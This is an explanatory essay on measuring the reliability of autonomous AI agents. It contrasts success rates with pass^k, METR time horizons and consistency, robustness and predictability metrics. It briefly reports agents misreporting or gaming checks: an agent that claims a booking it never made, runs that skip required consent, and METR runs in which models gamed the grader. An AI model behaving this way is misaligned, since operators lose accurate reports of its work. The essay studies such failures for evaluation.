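# Why task accuracy does not show whether an autonomous AI agent is reliable

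## What accuracy measures and how an agent differs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, with little or no human approval between actions. Businesses already use agents to write software and serve customers. Developers usually compare agents by the share of test tasks each completes. This score is based on accuracy, the standard measure for much simpler systems that give one answer to one question. A company that wants an agent to work alone needs to know its reliability, meaning how dependably it does what its users require for a stated length of work and under stated conditions. Researchers disagree about how well the score indicates reliability.

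### One output per input

A bank's credit scorer, for example, receives the details of one loan applicant and labels the applicant a good or bad risk. To compute its accuracy, the bank runs it on past customers whose repayment record it already knows and divides the number of correct labels by the number of customers. An image classifier's accuracy is likewise the fraction of photographs it labels correctly. According to *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), accuracy was the most common measure in machine-learning research.

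Accuracy is informative when four conditions hold. First, the items are separate, so a wrong label for one loan applicant does not affect the next applicant's case. Second, a wrong refusal costs roughly as much as a wrong approval. Third, the customers in the test resemble those who will apply next year. Fourth, a person or another process acts on the label. For example, a loan officer reads it, can ask for a payslip, and makes the decision.

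Statisticians had found problems with the assumptions about costs and test cases well before agents existed. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett considered a population with 999 ordinary cases for every interesting one. A rule that labels every case ordinary is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the interesting ones. They also doubted that the two kinds of error are ever equally serious, since mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. They proposed replacing accuracy with expected cost. For the bank, expected cost is the share of customers who are bad risks, times the fraction of them the scorer misses, times the cost of a miss, plus the corresponding product for good customers it turns away.

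Accuracy and cost can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose that 8.86% of loan applicants are bad risks, and that approving a bad risk costs 10 units while refusing a good one costs 1. A scorer that approves everybody is 91% accurate and costs an average of 0.89 units per applicant. A scorer that catches 80% of the bad risks but refuses 15% of the good ones is 85% accurate and costs 0.31 units per applicant.

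The 8.86% figure comes from real data in Hand (2006), *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, on 92,258 customers to whom a large British bank gave 24-month personal loans between 1993 and 1997. Hand built a classification rule on data from just before the start of a period and tracked its error rate from then on. The error rate rose even though the rule's coefficients stayed the same, so the customers must have changed. Lenders know this happens and rebuild such rules every few months.

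Accuracy has to be used carefully even on the tasks it was designed for, but the problems there are fairly simple to fix by weighting errors by how serious they are and drawing a new test set. With an agent, the assumptions behind accuracy fail because of what an agent is.

### An airline service agent

An airline might use an AI agent for customer service. A customer writes that she must fly on Sunday instead of Friday and would like a refund of any difference in price. The agent asks for her user ID and reservation number and looks up the booking. It checks her fare class against the airline's policy, searches Sunday's flights, tells her the new flight and the refund amount, and waits for her to confirm. Then it changes the booking and refunds the difference to her card.

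The policy here follows the one for the mock airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. Passengers may change flights if they hold an economy ticket but not a basic economy one, and the agent must get explicit consent before it alters the database. The booking software does not enforce the fare rule, so if the agent mistakes a basic economy ticket for an economy one and calls the tool to change the flight, the change goes through.

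A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations. The language model inside the agent only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *grader* is the test, program, person or other model that decides whether the run succeeded. For the airline, the obvious grader checks the database, because an agent can end a conversation by announcing a booking that does not exist. The *success rate* is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes, and is the usual headline score of an agent benchmark.

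The steps of a run are not separate items. The fare class that the agent reads early on decides which rule it applies next, which flights it offers and what it refunds. If it misreads the fare, every later step can be sensible given the one before and still be wrong for the customer. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the same difficulty in programs that learn to act by copying an expert, one of which steered a car in a racing game. The learner's own predictions change what it will see next, and this violates the assumption behind most statistical learning that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. A program might match the expert on nearly every frame of the expert's own driving and still leave the road, since its first small error puts the car at an angle the expert never had to correct. (Whether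 small errors compound over long tasks, or agents catch and repair them, is a matter for experiment.)

Counting right and wrong steps does not help much either, because the agent pursues one goal through the whole conversation. If twenty-nine of a run's thirty actions are right and the other sends $400 to a stranger's card, the run is a failure with a step accuracy of 97%. Another thirty-action run may include five mistaken searches that the agent notices and redoes, which lower its step accuracy to 83%, and still end with exactly the flight the customer wanted. Success rates avoid this problem by scoring the run as a whole, but they leave out most of the trajectory. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass in τ-bench even though the agent never asked for the consent that the policy requires.

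A goal that takes many steps also makes it harder to collect test cases that resemble real use. The customer's second message depends on the agent's first, so two runs of the same task can soon become different conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list in advance. The bank could at least sample last year's applicants, but many agents face no stable set of situations that testers could sample.

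The airline agent also carries out actions itself. Provost and Fawcett observed that classifications lead to actions with consequences, but in their examples the action was a separate step that somebody could decline to take. Of the thirteen tools in the mock airline, six write to the database and seven do not. A search for the wrong date wastes a second, while a wrong cancellation may lose a passenger her seat, but if either error makes the task fail, it lowers the success rate by the same amount.

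An autonomous agent also has no human reviewer, such as a loan officer, to check its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues describe the person reviewing a coding assistant's work as a backstop. A bad suggestion is a nuisance because the reviewer can catch it before it does anything. They argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, even though its success rate is the same in both uses.

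### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers have long used a separate term, reliability, for what accuracy leaves out. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses an international standard's definition, under which a reliable item can do what its users require of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim of reliability therefore means little until someone specifies the requirements, the time interval and the conditions.

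The airline agent's required function might be to settle each request within policy and change nothing the customer did not agree to. The duration might be one conversation or a month of service. The conditions would cover the tools, the fare rules, the languages customers write in and the state of the booking system. Accuracy does not account for duration. An agent with a 98% success rate that handles 500 requests a day fails ten times a day on average. Its success rate is the same whether those failures are scattered through the month or all fall on two days after an update to the fare database.

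Reliability engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition assumes an agreed idea of failure, a known distribution of demands, and a bounded set of operating conditions. None of these is settled for agents. If the airline agent makes the right change for the right customer but skips the identity check, one engineer will record a success and another a failure. These open questions are a good reason to be cautious about any single reliability figure, but they do not justify using the success rate as a substitute.

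### Two agents with the same success rate

Language models vary from run to run, so an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. Two statistics describe success over repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where tests can identify a working program among several attempts. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work like customer service, where every customer expects the right answer.

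If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of completing a task on each run has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of completing it three times in a row. For a benchmark with many tasks, this probability is calculated for each task first and then averaged. Raising the benchmark's average success rate to a power instead can give a badly wrong answer.

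Imagine two airline agents. Agent A always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing any task each time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (k = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

For A, p is 1 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so raising p to a power doesn't change it. For B, p is 0.8 on every task, so its chance of completing a task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If a tester runs each agent once on 100 tasks, A completes 80 and B completes 80, give or take about four, so the result doesn't distinguish them. A second run does, because A fails the same 20 tasks again, while B can be expected to complete about 64 tasks both times, 32 once and 4 not at all. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many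 papers give only pass@1, the plain success rate, and too often base it on a single run.

A tester does not know p and has to estimate it. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, five runs form ten possible pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six of those pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. A task with no successes scores zero on both statistics, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not prove the true chance of success is zero.

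Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, and some current ones are close to B. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once and only 12 every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty runs on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 430 of the tasks at least once and 44 on all twenty runs. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of tasks completed at least once (pass@20), at 94%, but completed only 18% on all twenty runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra came fifth by success rate but second by pass^20, so a buyer who needed an agent for repeated work would have ranked it higher than one who looked only at success rate.

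The difference matters because an airline can work around agent A's failures. Suppose A fails only on bookings that combine a travel certificate with two gift cards. The airline can send those to its staff, and A will handle the rest without error. Somebody has to find the pattern first, and a customer whose booking is in the fifth that A fails gains nothing by asking again. But because A fails on the same bookings each time, engineers can study the failures, and passing a test today is good evidence that A will pass it tomorrow.

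Agent B's failures are spread across all requests, so whichever ones the airline hands to staff, B still fails at one in five of the rest. The only safeguard is to check every run. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that approves a request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. Two customers in the same position could then get different answers, and the company could face a legal problem. Retrying works only if something can recognise the failed attempts and undo them, even though B's pass@5 is almost 1, because five attempts at a refund may issue five refunds.

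pass^k captures only part of what the engineers' definition asks for. It repeats one task under unchanged conditions, and it counts a harmless failure and a ruinous one alike. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability their nature. Not everyone thinks that the second needs its own yardstick. One view is that success rates will climb until the difference between A and B hardly matters; another, which Rabanser and colleagues have turned into twelve metrics, is that reliability needs measurements of its own. On a third view both put too much weight on success, and the thing to measure is how much harm an agent does when it fails.

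## The view that higher success rates will bring reliability

Agents A and B are easy to tell apart because each fails a fifth of the time. If each failed only one run in a thousand, A would complete 99.9% of tasks five times out of five, and B would complete 99.5%. Few airlines would pay to find out which agent they had bought, because the difference would be so small.

This is true whatever the pattern of an agent's failures. If an agent fails on a share f of its runs, the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs fails cannot be larger than k × f. With f at 0.2 and k at 5, that limit is 100%, so any share is possible, but with f at 0.001 it is 0.5%. A developer who raises the success rate high enough therefore gets consistent behaviour without measuring it separately.

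Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection against their own work in an appendix. A model with 100% accuracy succeeds every time, so it is consistent. It can also state complete confidence in every answer and be right, so it is calibrated. They compare this to fairness, where a perfectly accurate classifier makes no errors and so cannot make more about one group of people than another. They accept the argument for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" for anything less. Frontier models are far from perfect on realistic agent benchmarks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so Rabanser and colleagues expect the gap to last. Until it closes, two agents with equal scores can differ as A and B do. They add that a developer who knows where and why an agent fails is better able to raise its success rate.

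The point about harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this answer. Researchers write harder tests to tell new models apart, but an airline's refund requests do not get harder every year. The airline needs to know how fast failures disappear from work that stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues make a stronger point about robustness. An agent can do well on a benchmark and much worse after minor changes to the input, and the k × f limit applies only to tasks and conditions like those in the test.

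### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known data on how success changes with task difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. Models already succeeded almost every time on very short tasks, and they seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

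METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates.

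METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six independent times on each task. An automatic grader marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the grader and correct the scores for those runs.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from 1 towards 0 as the logarithm of human time increases. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

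p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The second, β, sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The hours in this result measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. METR also does not count many short tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A month of service at the airline is likewise thousands of short tasks, so a one-month horizon would not mean that the agent could get through the month without a failure.

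METR's runs are also evidence on whether real agents are more like A or B. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at all the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, across 26 models. If runs were independent and the fitted curve were right, about 60% of these sets would be unanimous, but 83% are. So on these software tasks, agents are much closer to A than GPT-5.2 was in the twenty-run test on business tasks. This helps the case for relying on capability, because an agent that fails a task on every run can't yet do it, and a more capable successor may be able to.

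### How fast the horizon is growing

The table shows three models for which both horizons are available. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces the figures for o3 and GPT-5 from METR's reports. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a note that METR published in March 2026.

| Model | METR's first measurement | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
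| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

Progress has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

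Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results from The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at the 50% threshold), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

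That is faster than METR's own staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours, about a working week.

### From 50% to 99%

An agent with a 50% horizon of a week fails half of its week-long tasks, which is too often to leave it unsupervised on them. METR publishes no 99% horizon, mainly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. But it notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

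If METR is right, the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon but remains a small fraction of it. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives it about a 19% chance of failing a one-hour task. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the slope of the curve stays the same, each doubling cuts the odds of failure by about a third. The failure rate on one-hour tasks would then reach 1% after seven or eight doublings, or a little over two years, and 0.1% after thirteen, or nearly four years. An airline's agent that handles 500 such tasks a day would still fail five times a day at the 1% rate and once every two days at the 0.1% rate.

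If METR's trend continues, the redundancy argument will hold for one-hour software tasks within a few years, and much sooner for one-minute tasks. The argument is serious, and "practically vacuous" is too dismissive a description of it. But it depends on the slope staying the same, and the table gives some reason to doubt that it will. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost eightfold, while the 80% horizon grew only three and a half times.

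Some of that difference may come from the choice of curve. METR explained in its March note that a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, while real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to about four, close to o3's ratio. With the steeper curve, the projected wait for a 1% failure rate on one-hour tasks shrinks to about fourteen months.

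Agents did fail on some trivial tasks, though, and those failures are the most important results in the data for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. In one alternative model, METR capped the chance of success at 99.5% however short the task, an idea it took from research showing that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. If agents have such a ceiling and it doesn't rise with their capability, longer horizons will never bring them to 99.9%. Neither METR's data, which cover only about 230 tasks, nor the curve fitted to them can settle whether this is the case. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the logistic shape as a convenience rather than an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down, and gets similar rankings of models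 from an exponential curve.

### How firm the estimates are

METR's note describes other choices that change the estimates. Fitting alternative curves that seem just as reasonable lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, excluding publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of optimisation problems on which the model did very well.

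The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

METR correctly replies that most of these variants stay inside its published confidence intervals, but the intervals are very wide. Cotra gives the one for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistics, since it can double or halve a horizon.

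Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They replaced METR's straight line with a single spline, a flexible curve, for all the models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in METR's suite are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predict unseen tasks better than the best of METR's logistic fits on all twelve of their measures. The estimates change most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

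They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than those in the suite, which then took at most about 30 hours. The forecast of falling failure rates on one-hour tasks has a similar weakness, because it assumes progress on long tasks carries over to short ones at a constant rate.

The trend has proved more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better engineers, which could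 make the doubling time wrong too.

The data give a buyer good evidence that next year's agents will fail less often than this year's at the same software task, but poor evidence of how often either year's agents will fail at it.

### People as the standard

METR's human times come only from people who finished the task, and many did not. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Since people fail too, agents could be judged against the people who do the work now. An airline's staff sometimes misread fares. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than they do, using it improves the airline's service, even if the agent is nowhere near 99%.

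*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* develops this argument with METR's data. The essay fits the same kind of logistic curve to the human attempts and defines an agent's horizon as the longest task at which it is more likely to succeed than a person. GPT-5 was more likely to succeed than METR's human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The testers' success rate falls to about 22% on 16-hour tasks, and the curve predicts about 3% on month-long tasks. On that basis, it makes little sense to require a 50% success rate, let alone 99%, before calling an agent equal to a person. The human-relative horizon was doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

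METR objects that its testers' success rate is too low because it did not give them a strong enough incentive to finish long tasks. The essay accepts that this baseline is weak and tries stronger ones. Using the measured human data, it projects that models will overtake people at every task length in September 2026. If people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, the date moves to the end of December 2026, and if they succeed on 80%, to April 2027. These dates are based on few data points and on human curves that extend far beyond any task METR had timed.

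A curve through GPT-5's two published horizons puts its success rate at a little over a third on 4.5-hour tasks, where it matches the testers, so both usually fail at tasks of that length. This may well show that GPT-5 is as capable as a contractor new to the project, but not that either should work without supervision. A company that hires a contractor normally has somebody review the work. Comparing GPT-5 with people is more useful for short, routine tasks, where people succeed nearly every time. But the human standard there is about 99%, if the research from which METR took its ceiling is right, so the two standards are nearly the same.

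### Beyond tasks that a program can grade

METR's suite consisted of self-contained software tasks with clear criteria that a program could check. METR acknowledges that most paid work is messier, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how their models perform on research tasks inside the two companies. Naam compares these with METR-style horizons, which he estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model in September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes.

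Naam's METR figures are extrapolations, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a large gap would fit METR's own expectation that horizons range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR also found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. To know when agents will be reliable at its own work, however, a company has to know where that work falls in the range, which METR's chart doesn't show.

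Success rates seem to be among the lowest on work that needs judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

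Newsroom America attributes the uneven progress to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to show. Rising success rates therefore give an operator only limited reassurance. If a program can check an agent's work, the operator can often run the same kind of check and discard the failures. The operator depends most on the agent's own reliability in work that no program can check, where success rates have risen most slowly.

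## The view that reliability needs its own measurements

When nobody can check an agent's work, its operator has to know beforehand how it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that operators cannot learn this from a success rate below 100%. In their newsletter, they complain that the AI industry lacks a good definition of reliability and good tools for measuring it. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It proposes twelve metrics for these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

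### Four dimensions from older industries

Rabanser and colleagues examined how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control judge whether a system is dependable, and found the same concerns in all of them, including consistency and robustness. A consistent system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Aviation standards require flight software to be deterministic, and nuclear standards require safety systems to respond within tight time limits every time. A robust system keeps working when conditions depart from normal. Aircraft makers test equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and chemical engineers trace how a small deviation in a process might spread through the plant.

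Predictability means that failures come in known forms. Nuclear engineers, for example, list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. Safety concerns how bad the failures are. Aviation, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours but allows minor faults to be much more common.

The metrics for agents follow these industries only loosely. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability that a plant will fail under fixed operating conditions, but none of the twelve metrics gives the probability that an agent will run for a stated period without failing. Rabanser and colleagues call the metrics a "working operationalization" and point out that software engineers counted defects long before they had a formal theory of reliability. Predictability also means something different for agents. The metrics test whether an agent's own stated confidence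 predicts its failures, whereas in a nuclear plant the engineers make the predictions.

Engineers usually count availability (how much of the time a system is running) and maintainability (how quickly staff can repair it) as part of dependability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out both, which in their view depend on the servers and not on the agent's behaviour.

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times (Rabanser and colleagues use five runs) and notes the share p of runs that succeed. The score is

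C_out = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs agree, meaning both succeed or both fail, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the score, (2p − 1)². A score of 1 means the runs always agree, and a score of 0 means they agree only half the time, like two coin tosses.

Agent A scores 1 because its p is either 1 or 0 on every task. Agent B scores 0.6², or 0.36, and two of its runs on the same task have the same outcome 68% of the time.

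An earlier version of this formula, in the February 2026 preprint, divided the variance of a task's outcomes by p(1 − p), which gives every task with mixed results the same score. With five runs, that score is −0.25 whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Four readers found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected version divides by 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent metrics, still prints the old formula, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version produced them.

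The corrected formula is still biased when a tester makes only a few runs. B has a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times out of five, and a task on which it does so looks perfectly consistent. With K runs per task, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

For B with five runs, this is 0.36 + 0.13, or about 0.49. An agent that succeeds on half its runs at every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. The bias shrinks as K grows, so a score from five runs is not comparable with one from twenty. A tester can remove the bias by using the share of all pairs of runs that agree, which is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two runs agree. Such an average over pairs is a U-statistic, and *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes U-statistics for measuring how consistent an agent's outputs are.

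An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure consistency separately from capability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead defines reliability as reproducible success. It measures the share of tasks on which every run succeeds (pass^k, with k equal to the number of runs), so an agent that always fails scores 0.

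*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes a third measure, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. In one of its examples, two agents both have 73% accuracy, but their intraclass correlations are 0.66 and 0.30.

| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Expected score from five runs | pass^5 | Intraclass correlation |
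|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always completes the same 80%) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B (80% chance on every task) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 99% chance on every task | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% chance on every task | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Always fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The intraclass correlation separates A from B most sharply, but it is also 0 for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task, because no task is harder for that agent than any other. Outcome consistency handles this case better, but it depends more on capability than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. If B's success rate rises to 99% on every task and nothing else changes, its consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.96, as people who rely on higher success rates would predict.

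The two trajectory metrics compare what the agent did on different runs. The distributional version asks whether it used the same mix of actions:

C_traj (mix) = 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if two runs used each type of action in the same proportions and 1 if they had no type of action in common. The sequential version asks whether the actions came in the same order:

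C_traj (order) = 1 − the average edit distance between pairs of runs.

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Suppose the airline agent finds the customer, finds the booking, searches flights and changes the booking. On the next run, it searches flights before it finds the booking. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first metric gives 1. The second gives 0.5 because two of the four actions must be substituted. Order matters when something interrupts the agent. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after. If it stops between the two steps, some customers will have been charged for goods that may be out of stock, while others will not have been charged.

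The last consistency metric covers resources such as money, time and tool calls:

C_res = exp(−average coefficient of variation).

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The measure counts only successful runs, so that runs that fail early aren't mistaken for cheap successes.

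In these tests, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' random sampling wherever they could. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen to maximise accuracy.

### Robustness

All three robustness metrics have the same form:

R = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1.

The *fault robustness* test makes tools fail sometimes. The *environment robustness* test has the tools return the same information in a different format. Its medium setting, for example, changes 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and renames the fields in a flight record. The *prompt robustness* test rewords the user's request. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes five versions of each request as a hurried person would, with typos and abbreviations. The published procedure removes only stray formatting and very short versions, so if GPT-4o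 accidentally changes what the user wants, any resulting failure counts against the agent.

The fault test is milder than it first appears. Each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. But in the published pseudocode, the software that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so if the real code works the same way, the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with an hour-long outage of the booking system.

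Dividing by normal accuracy can also make weak agents look more reliable than they are. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% scores 0.9, the same as one that falls from 90% to 81%, although the weaker agent has lost two tasks in a hundred and the stronger one has lost nine. The weak agent may also have an easier test, because the few tasks it can do are probably the simplest and the least likely to go wrong when the wording changes. For very good agents, the ratio hides the increase in failures, which is what an operator most wants to know. A fall from 99% to 98% scores 0.99, even though the number of failures has doubled.

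Rabanser and colleagues divide by normal accuracy to separate robustness from capability, and they accept that other methods may suit some uses better. An operator can avoid most of the problem by looking at the two accuracies as well as the ratio.

### Predictability

To compute the predictability metrics, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it got the task right.

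*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts the tasks into bins by confidence and computes

P_cal = 1 − the average gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin,

with larger bins counting for more. *Discrimination* is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it completes than to tasks it fails. The metric is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The *Brier score* combines the two. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

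P_brier = 1 − the average of (c − y)².

Here are the scores for three agents that each complete 80% of their tasks:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 100% on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

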